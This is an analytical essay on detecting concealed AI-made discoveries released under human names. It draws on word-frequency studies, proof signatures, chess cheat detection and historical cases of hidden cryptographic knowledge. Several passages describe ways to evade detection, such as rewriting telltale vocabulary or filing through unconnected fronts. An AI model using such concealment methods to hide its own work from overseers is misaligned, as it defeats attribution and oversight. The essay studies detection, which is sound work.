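METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide for mathematics and a poor one for chemistry. The secret system would presumably improve too, and an owner that kept its lead could go on releasing results slowly for much longer. But each discovery would still lose its value once public models could produce it.

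The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations shows how short the wait can be. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years. According to the summary of both sides' accounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. It concerned the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid, and many specialists saw it as a step towards the full problem. *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that they had a computer-checked proof by 22 August and then began turning the machine's arguments into readable papers.

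On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. It set an internal model to work on all the open ones. Roughly 10,000 agents, copies of the system working in parallel, reached a proof on 5 September, after 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced it three days later. Buckmaster and Alpöge had hurriedly published their own result the night before, so their lead had lasted a little over three weeks.

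People disagree about how much OpenAI owed to the pair. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted the same method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the company had not used their prompt, models or proof, and that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But the model's solution of the full problem followed a similar method, which two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had originally developed. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. Axios reports that the company denies any ties to other research.

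The undisputed part of the episode is enough to show why slow release would be difficult. By OpenAI's own account, it started work partly because of a rumour that somebody had succeeded. An organisation with a stock of disguised results must therefore keep even their existence secret, since a rival with a strong model may need only a hint about which problems to try. The episode also shows how clusters of breakthroughs can have a mundane cause. Two teams produced major results on the same equations within weeks of each other, and an observer who treated the results as independent would have greatly overestimated how surprising they were.

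According to Buckmaster, OpenAI offered to wait for the pair to publish, or to have Buckmaster write a paper about OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The offer shows that a company with a machine-made proof may have practical reasons to want a respected outside mathematician as the author, though it doesn't imply that the paper would have hidden the model's role.

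A rival who first files a patent on a drug or material can take the whole market, not just the credit as in mathematics. A company with a stock of secret drug designs would therefore want to file quickly. It could sell the drugs slowly, but keeping its number of patent filings low would risk losing the patents. It could still spread the applications over companies with no visible connection, as Tegmark's Omegas did, and an observer would then have to discover the common owner before adding up their filings.

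## Examining the style of the results

An organisation that releases discoveries slowly, or under the names of people with no visible connection, can keep every count normal. But it still has to publish the discoveries, so an observer can read them and look for a *signature*, a measurable feature that is more common in results from a particular source. A signature can be in the prose, such as a frequently used verb, or in the discovery, such as the kind of argument used to solve the problem.

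A paper's wording alone can mislead an observer about whether a human or an AI found the proof. A chatbot may have polished the English of a human's proof, or a person may have written up an AI's proof by hand.

### Measuring AI's share of the prose

During the COVID pandemic, researchers estimated its death toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did the same with words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Using 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. Then they extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with its actual share that year.

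"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected from the trend. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words appeared far more often than expected, and almost all of them were about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 such words, of which 379 were words of style, mostly verbs.

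If nothing else had made "potential" more popular, language models must have processed at least 5.2 per cent of the abstracts. The true share would be higher, because many processed abstracts don't contain the word. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts with at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024.

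Weixin Liang and colleagues had earlier tried to estimate the share itself instead of a minimum. Their mixture method has three steps:

1. Collect texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, and have a language model produce or revise similar texts.
2. Measure how often each word occurs in the human texts and in the model's texts.
3. Treat new papers as a mixture of the two, and find the proportions that make their actual word counts most probable.

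The reasoning is easiest to follow with one word. Suppose people use it in a share *h* of their abstracts, a language model uses it in a share *m*, and the model has worked on a share *a* of all abstracts. The word should then appear in a share

*q* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *am*, which gives *a* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, report that the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33 per cent that the earlier trend predicted. If 90 per cent of abstracts written with help from language models contain "these", then 30 per cent of all the abstracts were written with such help. If 60 per cent contain it, the share is 63 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on this assumed rate, *m*, which varies with the model and what the author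 asked it to do. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 18 per cent (Liang's) and 35 per cent.

Liang's group also applied the method to peer reviews. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites its estimate that language models had substantially modified 16.9 per cent of the sentences in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. A later analysis, in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), covered 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Signs of AI grew most and fastest in computer science, and were much weaker in mathematics.

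The 2026 update by Holzwarth and colleagues avoids guessing *m*. No word can appear in more than 100 per cent of abstracts, so setting *m* to 1 gives a minimum for *a*, which for "these" is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 per cent. With a large enough set of words, nearly every model-edited text contains at least one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate. In a simulation, this method came within two percentage points of the true share.

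Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers, and estimated that language models had helped to write 77 per cent of those from 2025 and 89 per cent of those from December 2025. Comparing extracts of equal length, they found AI's help in 68 per cent of Discussion sections and 32 per cent of Methods sections. They assumed that human vocabulary would have continued along its 2018–2022 trend for three more years. But people may have picked up words from reading AI's prose, or started to avoid them, and the researchers don't know which effect is stronger. Still, their figures roughly match a mid-2025 survey in which over 70 per cent of respondents said they used a language model for writing help.

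### Why word counts cannot settle a single case

Suppose an observer finds "these" in one suspicious abstract from December 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models had worked on 68 per cent of that month's abstracts. With this figure, the equation gives *m* ≈ 0.58, so the likelihood ratio is 0.58 / 0.33, or about 1.8. Finding the word raises the probability that a model edited this abstract from 68 to 79 per cent.

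A rare word can be stronger evidence. In 2024, "delves" appeared in abstracts 28 times as often as the old trend predicted, so about 27 in 28 of the abstracts that contained it would not have done so under that trend. But few abstracts contain "delves", so its absence is almost no evidence.

Even knowing for certain that AI was used to write a paper would barely help an observer tell whether AI made the discovery. Suppose every falsely attributed biomedical paper showed signs of AI writing, and so did 89 per cent of honest ones. Finding those signs would multiply the odds of false attribution by only 1 / 0.89, or about 1.12. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for researchers, concludes that AI use in research is becoming a problem of governance rather than detection. That seems right for prose at least, since a perfect detector would flag most of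 the literature.

Rewriting removes the signal altogether if authors replace the telltale words until their AI-assisted text uses each one as often as human text does. In that case *m* equals *h*, and the equation gives *q* = *h* whatever the value of *a*, so the counts would look the same whether AI had written none of the text or all of it. An organisation hiding an AI discovery could easily pay an editor to do this rewriting. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may use language models as often as other people but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. This might explain part of the gap between countries in the 2026 update, which estimates AI use in 28 per cent of papers from Britain and 85 per cent from South Korea. An observer who treated AI prose as suspicious would therefore mostly accuse people writing in their second language.

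### Ideas borrowed from other papers

The style of a discovery is harder to change than its wording. An observer can test possible signatures of AI work on the results openly credited to AI in 2026, but a feature of these results is a signature only if it is less common in human results.

One possible sign of AI work is a proof that joins ideas from distant papers. Quanta Magazine says the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The ten results OpenAI announced in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), also relied on existing ideas. One of the results answers a long-standing question in group theory, the study of collections of objects that combine according to fixed rules, such as the rotations of a cube. The question was whether every group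 is sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups can approximate it, and OpenAI's model proved that at least one is not.

In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reports that specialists who read the proof found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-authored both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Because the papers shared an author, their ideas weren't very distant, and the model's achievement was to connect them.

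Even October's result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which Leech and colleagues call unprecedented if true, fits this pattern. The 199-page manuscript presents its main contribution as a way to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* sorts AI's advances in general into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

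People also work this way. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, a post by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, observes that AI's clever arguments often turn out to have precedents, but adds that much good human mathematics also consists of combining existing knowledge. Some celebrated human proofs join fields much further apart than Thom's two papers. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg used ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods, to prove a theorem about evenly spaced patterns in sets of whole numbers. This wasn't suspicious, because Furstenberg was an expert in ergodic theory, but it might have been if a biologist had published the proof.

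The August results also led to complaints about missing credit. One result improves the best known limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University told Howlett that the proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Miller called the neglect of earlier work "completely systematic" and said it pointed to research misconduct. The work of Miller and Thom also contradicts OpenAI's statement that the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and the company later changed the wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas behind the soficity result, and blamed the company's publicity instead.

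An uncredited argument could be a sign of a disguised AI, because a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of where it came from. In a paper under a human name, this would look like plagiarism or a careless literature search, both of which were common long before AI. But the observer could ask where the argument came from. An author who took it from Miller's paper should remember reading it, and one who rediscovered it should be able to explain how. An organisation could avoid the question by having a specialist check the references before publication. OpenAI is already trying to improve its citations. It consulted an independent advisory group for October's release and set up a procedure for revising papers and citations.

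### Repeated techniques and unusual range

In October, Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts that both papers now appear in the solutions, but also recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. The repetition would not have seemed odd if both solutions had appeared under Sauer's name.

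It would be more suspicious if several unconnected people used the same technique in their papers. But anybody can use a technique once it is published, as happened after the unit distance result, so the observer should look for one that two unconnected authors used before either had published it. Independent rediscovery does happen, particularly when a recent paper has suggested the idea, but three or four such cases involving the same small group of techniques would be hard to explain as coincidence. This test could work even on papers that a paper mill sold to scattered customers, but it needs an expert who reads across many fields and recognises the same idea in different notation.

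Range is a third candidate. OpenAI's ten August results covered subjects including high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras and quantum complexity. The mathematician Xiaolei Wu found that the group theory section of the October list contained almost all of the field's major open problems. No human specialist has had a record like that, so range distinguishes the openly credited AI results from human work better than any other feature.

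This sign is much less reliable for a single paper. Yitang Zhang, who proved the theorem on bounded gaps between primes, had written his doctoral thesis on the Jacobian conjecture. Public AI also lets more mathematicians work outside their own field every month, whether or not they disclose using it. An organisation can still release each discovery under a suitable specialist's name.

### The supposed preference for counterexamples

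A counterexample disproves a general statement by giving one case where it fails. In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding counterexamples. These included counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture, and a non-sofic group. If AI systems are unusually good at finding counterexamples, a researcher who suddenly produces many might be getting them from AI.

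Gowers warned that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. The Russian mathematician Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond a certain point is the sum of three primes. Nobody calls this a counterexample to the statement that no such point exists, though one could, because all the difficulty lies in proving something about every large odd number and the starting point matters little. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers thought that one of AI's famous results was not really a counterexample either.

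The October release doesn't suggest any strong preference for counterexamples. Leech and colleagues counted 78 among its 372 results, or 21 per cent. Whether a counterexample is evidence of AI work depends on how common they are in human work. If they made up 25 per cent of human results, a counterexample would have a likelihood ratio of 0.21 / 0.25, or 0.84, and would be very slight evidence that a person found it. If they made up 10 per cent, the ratio would be 2.1, which is still too weak to support an accusation. The August impression probably came from a small sample of famous cases. A counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture is also easy to check and to explain in a newspaper.

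Borrowed ideas, repeated techniques and range need the same comparison with human work. Without figures for both AI and human work, an observer can't calculate a likelihood ratio for these features and has only impressions, which a larger sample may overturn. The features of the published AI results might also reflect what OpenAI asked for and chose to release. Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not said how it selected its problems, and Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts. A secret system that another organisation had trained for chemistry might produce results with quite different features.

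### How chess catches cheats

Chess has the most developed method for detecting people who pass off a machine's decisions as their own. A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and finds moves, and the best engines are far stronger than any human player. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international chess master, built a statistical model that compares a player's moves with an engine's. Regan and Guy Haworth described an early version in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011).

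For each position, the engine estimates how much worse each legal move is than the best one, measured in pawns. Call this difference *d*. The model then predicts how often a player of a given rating would choose each move. If the probability of the best move is *p*₁, the probability *p* of another move satisfies

log *p* = log *p*₁ × e^((*d*/*s*)^*c*)

and the probabilities of all the legal moves add up to 1. The number *s* measures how small a difference the player can detect, and *c* how reliably the player avoids larger mistakes. Regan estimates both from many games by players at each rating level.

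Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the second and third best are 0.1 and 0.5 pawns worse than the best. With *s* = 0.09 and *c* = 0.5, which might describe a strong grandmaster, the model predicts that the player will choose the best move 67 per cent of the time, the second 32 per cent and the third 1 per cent. With *s* = 0.2, for a weaker player, the figures are 59, 34 and 7 per cent. The stronger player is expected to agree with the engine more often, so agreement alone is not suspicious.

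Next, Regan adds up the probabilities over a whole tournament, leaving out the opening moves, which players memorise. Suppose the model predicts that a player will choose the engine's favourite move in 140 of 250 positions, with a standard deviation of about 8, and the player chooses it 172 times. That is about four standard deviations above the prediction, which would happen by luck about once in 44,000 tournaments. With 100,000 players in a year, it would still happen to about two innocent ones. This is the same problem as testing 500 laboratories, and chess officials want a larger deviation if they have no physical evidence.

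The best-known test of these methods began in September 2022, when the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day and later accused Niemann of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating in online games when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. In October, the website Chess.com published its *Hans Niemann Report*, which concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. The report also called aspects of his rapid rise in in-person chess suspicious, but found no concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated in person against Carlsen or anyone else.

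FIDE, the international chess federation, reached its decision in December 2023 and fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Its investigators, who used Regan's analysis, also found no statistical evidence that Niemann had cheated in person. They estimated that he had cheated in 32 to 55 online games. The two bodies agreed about the in-person games and agreed that Niemann had cheated online, but their counts of the online games differed by a factor of two or more, even though investigators can see every move in chess.

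A careful cheat is harder to catch. In the example above, suppose the 250 positions came from nine games and the player took one hint in each, at the moment that mattered most. The hints might win the player several games, but they would add at most nine matches to the total, which is little more than one standard deviation.

In a tournament, a chess player makes hundreds of comparable recorded choices, each from a known list of legal moves. Scientists leave no similar record. A paper may contain one decisive idea, equivalent to a single hint in chess, and nobody can list the ideas its author might have had instead. Scientists also have no rating that predicts how good their next idea will be. Citation counts and prizes are poor substitutes because they reflect past work that an AI may also have done.

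Science also lacks a reference engine. A chess investigator can run the cheat's engine, or one that usually chooses the same moves. The closest equivalent in science is to give the same problem to a public chatbot that predates the paper and has no internet access, because otherwise it might repeat the answer. But if an organisation has a hidden capability, the observer would need the hidden system itself to make the comparison.

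### How a signature fades

People who study a machine's play begin to play like it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, with moves that astonished professionals. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 to see how human play changed afterwards. They judged each move by using a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's choice.

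Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had previously recorded in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. The study can't prove that the programs caused the change, but professionals had begun training with them, and it is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden improvement. An unfamiliar and excellent move could have been some evidence of a machine soon after the match, but a few years later it might only have shown that the player had studied beforehand.

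When mathematicians adopt a kind of argument common in AI proofs, its likelihood ratio can fall sharply. Suppose the argument appears in 60 per cent of AI proofs and 10 per cent of human ones, so its likelihood ratio is 6. If mathematicians start using it in 40 per cent of their proofs, the ratio falls to 1.5, although the AI hasn't changed.

Mathematicians may learn from machines even faster than Go players did. As djbinder points out, Go is a contest between people, whereas mathematics is cumulative. Mathematicians who read a proof can use its method as well as its result. Within weeks of the unit distance disproof, human mathematicians had substantially improved on it. An observer who described the style of that proof in May and searched for it in July would have found it in honest human work. The observer therefore has to compare a suspicious result with human papers from the same months,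 not with those written before the AI results appeared.

A hidden system's habits might remain distinctive for longer because outsiders can't train with it, though they can still learn from its discoveries if the organisation publishes them under human names. However, the observer has no results that are known to come from the system, and so can't learn its habits.

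## Past cases where results betrayed secret knowledge, or failed to

Observers have no confirmed case of false attribution to learn from. But governments have hidden scientific knowledge before, and in several cases we now know what outsiders saw and whether they drew the right conclusion. Most involve codes, because intelligence agencies have long employed mathematicians whose work they don't publish.

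### Ultra

The reconnaissance flights that protected Ultra, Britain's wartime codebreaking operation, worked best in the Mediterranean. The codebreakers often knew a supply convoy's route before it left port. The British sent an aircraft to fly within sight of the convoy before attacking, so the Germans and Italians thought the aircraft had found it. According to a much-repeated story, the British once had no time for a flight, so they radioed congratulations to an invented spy in Naples, in a code they expected the Germans to read.

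In 1941, the Germans could see that the British kept finding their ships. In early summer, the Royal Navy sank or captured a string of German supply ships in the Atlantic within a few weeks. The Admiralty had meant to spare two so that the losses would look less complete, but British warships found them by chance. That September, a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde islands where German submarines had arranged to meet. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the British were reading messages enciphered on Enigma, the German cipher machine.

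The head of naval communications, Erhard Maertens, investigated and concluded that Enigma was secure. Another inquiry in 1943 reached the same conclusion. By then German codebreakers were reading some British reports of U-boat positions, so the Germans could check how the British might have obtained each one. They decided that sightings, radar and bearings taken on radio transmissions could account for all but two or three of the positions.

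The investigators went wrong partly because they judged Enigma by its number of settings, which was about 1.6 × 10²⁰ for a common army version. They were right that nobody could try them all, but the British didn't need to. They guessed a phrase in a message, such as the opening of a weather report, and used machines to eliminate every setting inconsistent with it. Maertens was also judging ciphers that his own service was responsible for.

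The inquiry also erred by asking only whether each loss could have an ordinary explanation. Suppose a typical loss was twice as probable if the British were reading Enigma as if they weren't. One such loss is weak evidence, but ten independent ones would together be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. The real losses weren't independent, since better radar would explain many of them at once. The most informative were therefore the few that radar couldn't explain, and the inquiry set these aside as doubtful. An observer who asks only whether the named author could have written each paper would make the same mistake.

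The Germans never established during the war that the British were reading Enigma messages, and most of the public learned it from a British insider's memoir in 1974. Dönitz still benefited from his suspicion. In February 1942 his Atlantic U-boats began using a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, and the British couldn't read their messages for about ten months.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

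In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything, and reported it in the American journal Physical Review. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that papers on nuclear fission had almost disappeared from British and American journals. The leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

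Flyorov was right about the secret work. American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers voluntarily in 1940, about a year and a half before he noticed their silence.

He had a good baseline, because physicists had published about 100 papers on fission in 1939. Even if interest had fallen to ten papers a year, the probability of six months passing without one would be only 0.7 per cent by the Poisson formula. The war had taken many physicists away from their normal research, but that general disruption wouldn't have removed one subject so thoroughly while the journals still carried other physics.

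Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies had obtained British documents about a bomb, so their government already had better evidence than the letter when it ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942.

Flyorov's method could reveal a hidden AI capability if its developers used to publish their research and suddenly stopped. It would work less well today because AI companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons. Looking for missing papers in mathematics or chemistry would also be no use, since an organisation that released AI discoveries under human names would keep publishing in those fields.

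### The Data Encryption Standard

A team at IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. IBM published the whole algorithm, including eight tables called S-boxes that each replace six bits of data with four, but not its reasons for choosing those tables. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, had advised IBM and tried to persuade it to shorten the key, so many people suspected that the tables hid a weakness only the NSA could exploit.

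Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Each round of DES combines the key with both messages, and the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two results, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. If one of DES's tables turns one input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can use this bias to work out the key.

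The attack let outsiders measure how good the tables were. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) replaced them with random ones and found that 97 per cent of such sets could be broken with about one million (2²⁰) pairs of messages. A comparable attack on the real cipher needed about 2⁵⁷ pairs, but changing a single entry in one of its tables could reduce that to 2³⁷. Their best attack on the unaltered cipher needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which was still impractical.

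This comparison, which makes the real tables more than 100 billion times as resistant as most random ones, uses the wrong baseline. Each row of a DES table visibly contains every possible output exactly once, and a designer might choose that for tidiness, without secret knowledge. Biham and Shamir estimated that over 90 per cent of ciphers with random tables of this kind would fall to attacks with 2⁴³ to 2⁴⁷ pairs. The real tables were therefore at least 1,000 times as resistant as most tables with the same visible structure, which is still hard to attribute to luck.

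Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book on differential cryptanalysis went to press, Don Coppersmith of IBM's DES team told them that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the cipher's tables to resist it. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, listed the design rules and explained that, after discussions with the NSA, the team had kept them secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

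Outsiders were right that the designers knew something they weren't saying, but wrong that the designers had used this knowledge to weaken the cipher. Outsiders took about 16 years to discover the secret.

The tables also give some idea of what the designers didn't know. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis. Coppersmith described a stronger rule that would have protected better against this attack, and recalled that the team's criteria had not included it. This suggests that the team hadn't fully anticipated Matsui's attack, though it could also have knowingly accepted the risk. Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack the team had known, so outsiders could infer only a minimum level of knowledge from the tables.

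### Flame

In May 2012, security researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, espionage software that had mostly infected computers in Iran. It spread by posing as a Windows update, with a forged certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.

The forgery exploited MD5, an old hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and a company that signs a file signs this string instead of the file itself. Flame's makers constructed two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one harmless and one that let them sign software as Microsoft. They got Microsoft's system to sign the harmless one, and that signature was also valid for the other.

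Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped invent this kind of attack and release a program for it in 2009. According to CWI, he first assumed Flame's makers had used that program. He then checked the certificate with a tool he describes in *Counter-cryptanalysis*. All published attacks on MD5 rely on a limited number of differences between the two colliding files. Given only one of the files, the tool tries 222 published combinations of differences. For each, it calculates what the matching part of the other file would have been and checks whether the two parts lead to the same hash. The chance that it would flag a file not made by a collision attack is about 222 / 2¹²⁸, or less than one in 10³⁶.

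Nobody has found the harmless certificate, but the tool recovered the colliding part of it from the forged one. The differences spread through the calculation in a way that didn't match any published attack. Within about three weeks of Flame's discovery, CWI announced that Flame's makers had used an unknown attack variant whose design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". In eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, Roel Schouwenberg of the security company Kaspersky said that very few people in the world could have done it.

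Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, studied the same certificate more closely and reconstructed much of the method. They estimated that each attempt took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores, which was about 27 times as much computation as the best published attack needed. They concluded that the makers had real expertise but found no sign of superior techniques, and noted that the public program might have been enough. The makers had no obvious reason to hold back better methods, because nobody had yet published a way to detect such attacks.

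So Flame's makers had an unpublished method, but apparently not one that exceeded what the public could do. An unfamiliar technique in a suspicious proof could likewise reflect either abilities beyond the public's or just a different method. Stevens could tell which was true of Flame because he could estimate how much computation its attack and the published one required. It is much harder to estimate how much thinking a proof took.

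The certificate also couldn't show who made Flame. Fillinger and Stevens cite a Washington Post report, based on unnamed officials and experts, that Flame was a joint American and Israeli project. Analysis of the certificate supplied evidence for the early steps of the four-step inference at the start, but the link to particular organisations came from the newspaper's sources.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

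Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages generally had to share a key first. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, showed that in principle this wasn't necessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography, and a method like Williamson's, in 1976. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks' method. They became famous for it, and GCHQ revealed only in December 1997 that its own staff had been first.

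During those years GCHQ made little or no practical use of the methods, partly because computers were too slow for them, so outsiders had no equipment to take apart and no unusual messages to intercept. The agency's mathematicians didn't normally publish, so nobody could notice that they had stopped. Diffie heard rumours and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis revealed little.

A company that profits from false attribution has to release some of its discoveries, so it can't hide them all. But it could keep most of them secret, as GCHQ did, and publish only a few. The number released would not show how many it had kept back.

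The MIT group found RSA independently, but anyone who learned in 1978 that GCHQ already had the method would naturally have suspected a leak. Similarly, if a company turns out to have had a secret AI proof of a theorem before a mathematician published one, that doesn't prove the mathematician got it from the company.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 the US standards institute NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign and encrypt data. For each one, the NSA had supplied a *seed*, a string of 20 bytes that determines one of the numbers in the equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. If the agency knew of a weakness that affected a small fraction of curves, it could have tried seed after seed until one produced a weak curve.

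There were reasonable grounds for suspicion about the NIST curves. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2019, NIST replied to a records request about the origin of the curves' seeds that it had no relevant documents (MuckRock, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The NSA could easily have avoided this suspicion by taking the seeds from the digits of pi, as the designers of a rival set of curves did in 2005.

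Others doubted that there was a backdoor. In 2015 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that the NSA was unlikely to have known in the 1990s of a weakness that other cryptographers still hadn't found. They also recalled that when NIST proposed a signature method developed by the NSA in the early 1990s, supporters of the competing RSA method claimed that it contained a backdoor.

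Only Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the NSA, gave an account of where the seeds came from. He told the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein in 2014 that he recalled generating them from a humorous English sentence but had forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for whoever found the sentence.

In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model to trace the NIST elliptic curve seeds to an ordinary random number generator called drand48, not to a sentence. Somebody had started the generator with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds, and awarded the prize (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

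The discovery limits what the NSA could have done, though it doesn't reveal anybody's intentions. Even if the agency could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years as the starting time, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, it would have had only about a billion possibilities, or 2³⁰. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the NSA might have found a curve in a hypothetical weak class, but their technique needed about 2⁷⁰ possibilities, roughly a trillion times as many.

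The generator produced about as many usable seeds that the NSA didn't publish as ones it did, and Valsorda couldn't find a rule that explains which ones the agency skipped. He suggests that a bug might be responsible. Because he couldn't explain the omissions, he allowed for the choice of 16 seeds, so he doesn't need a full explanation to rule out Bernstein and Lange's technique.

The suspicion lasted for many years. Cook says it held back adoption of the curves, and Valsorda thinks it damaged confidence in sound cryptography, although Anthropic says most researchers already trusted the curves. Solinas seems to have been honest, but he was wrong about how he had produced his own best-known work. So if an interviewed author misdescribes how they produced a proof years ago, that is weak evidence of false attribution.

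### What separates the cases

| Case | Was the secret in use? | What outsiders could examine | Reference for what was publicly possible | Time to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Yes | Losses at sea | Misleading: the number of Enigma settings | Not found during the war |
| Fission research | Yes | Journals with missing papers | Good: the fission papers of 1939 | About a year and a half |
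| DES | Yes | The published tables | None until about 1990 | About 16 years |
| Flame | Yes | One forged certificate | Very good: published attacks on MD5 | More than two years after the forgery, but about three weeks after Flame's discovery |
| GCHQ | Hardly | Nothing | Good from 1976, with nothing to compare | Not found; GCHQ announced it after 27 years |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | No backdoor known | The published seeds | Partial: known attacks on elliptic curves | 26 years |

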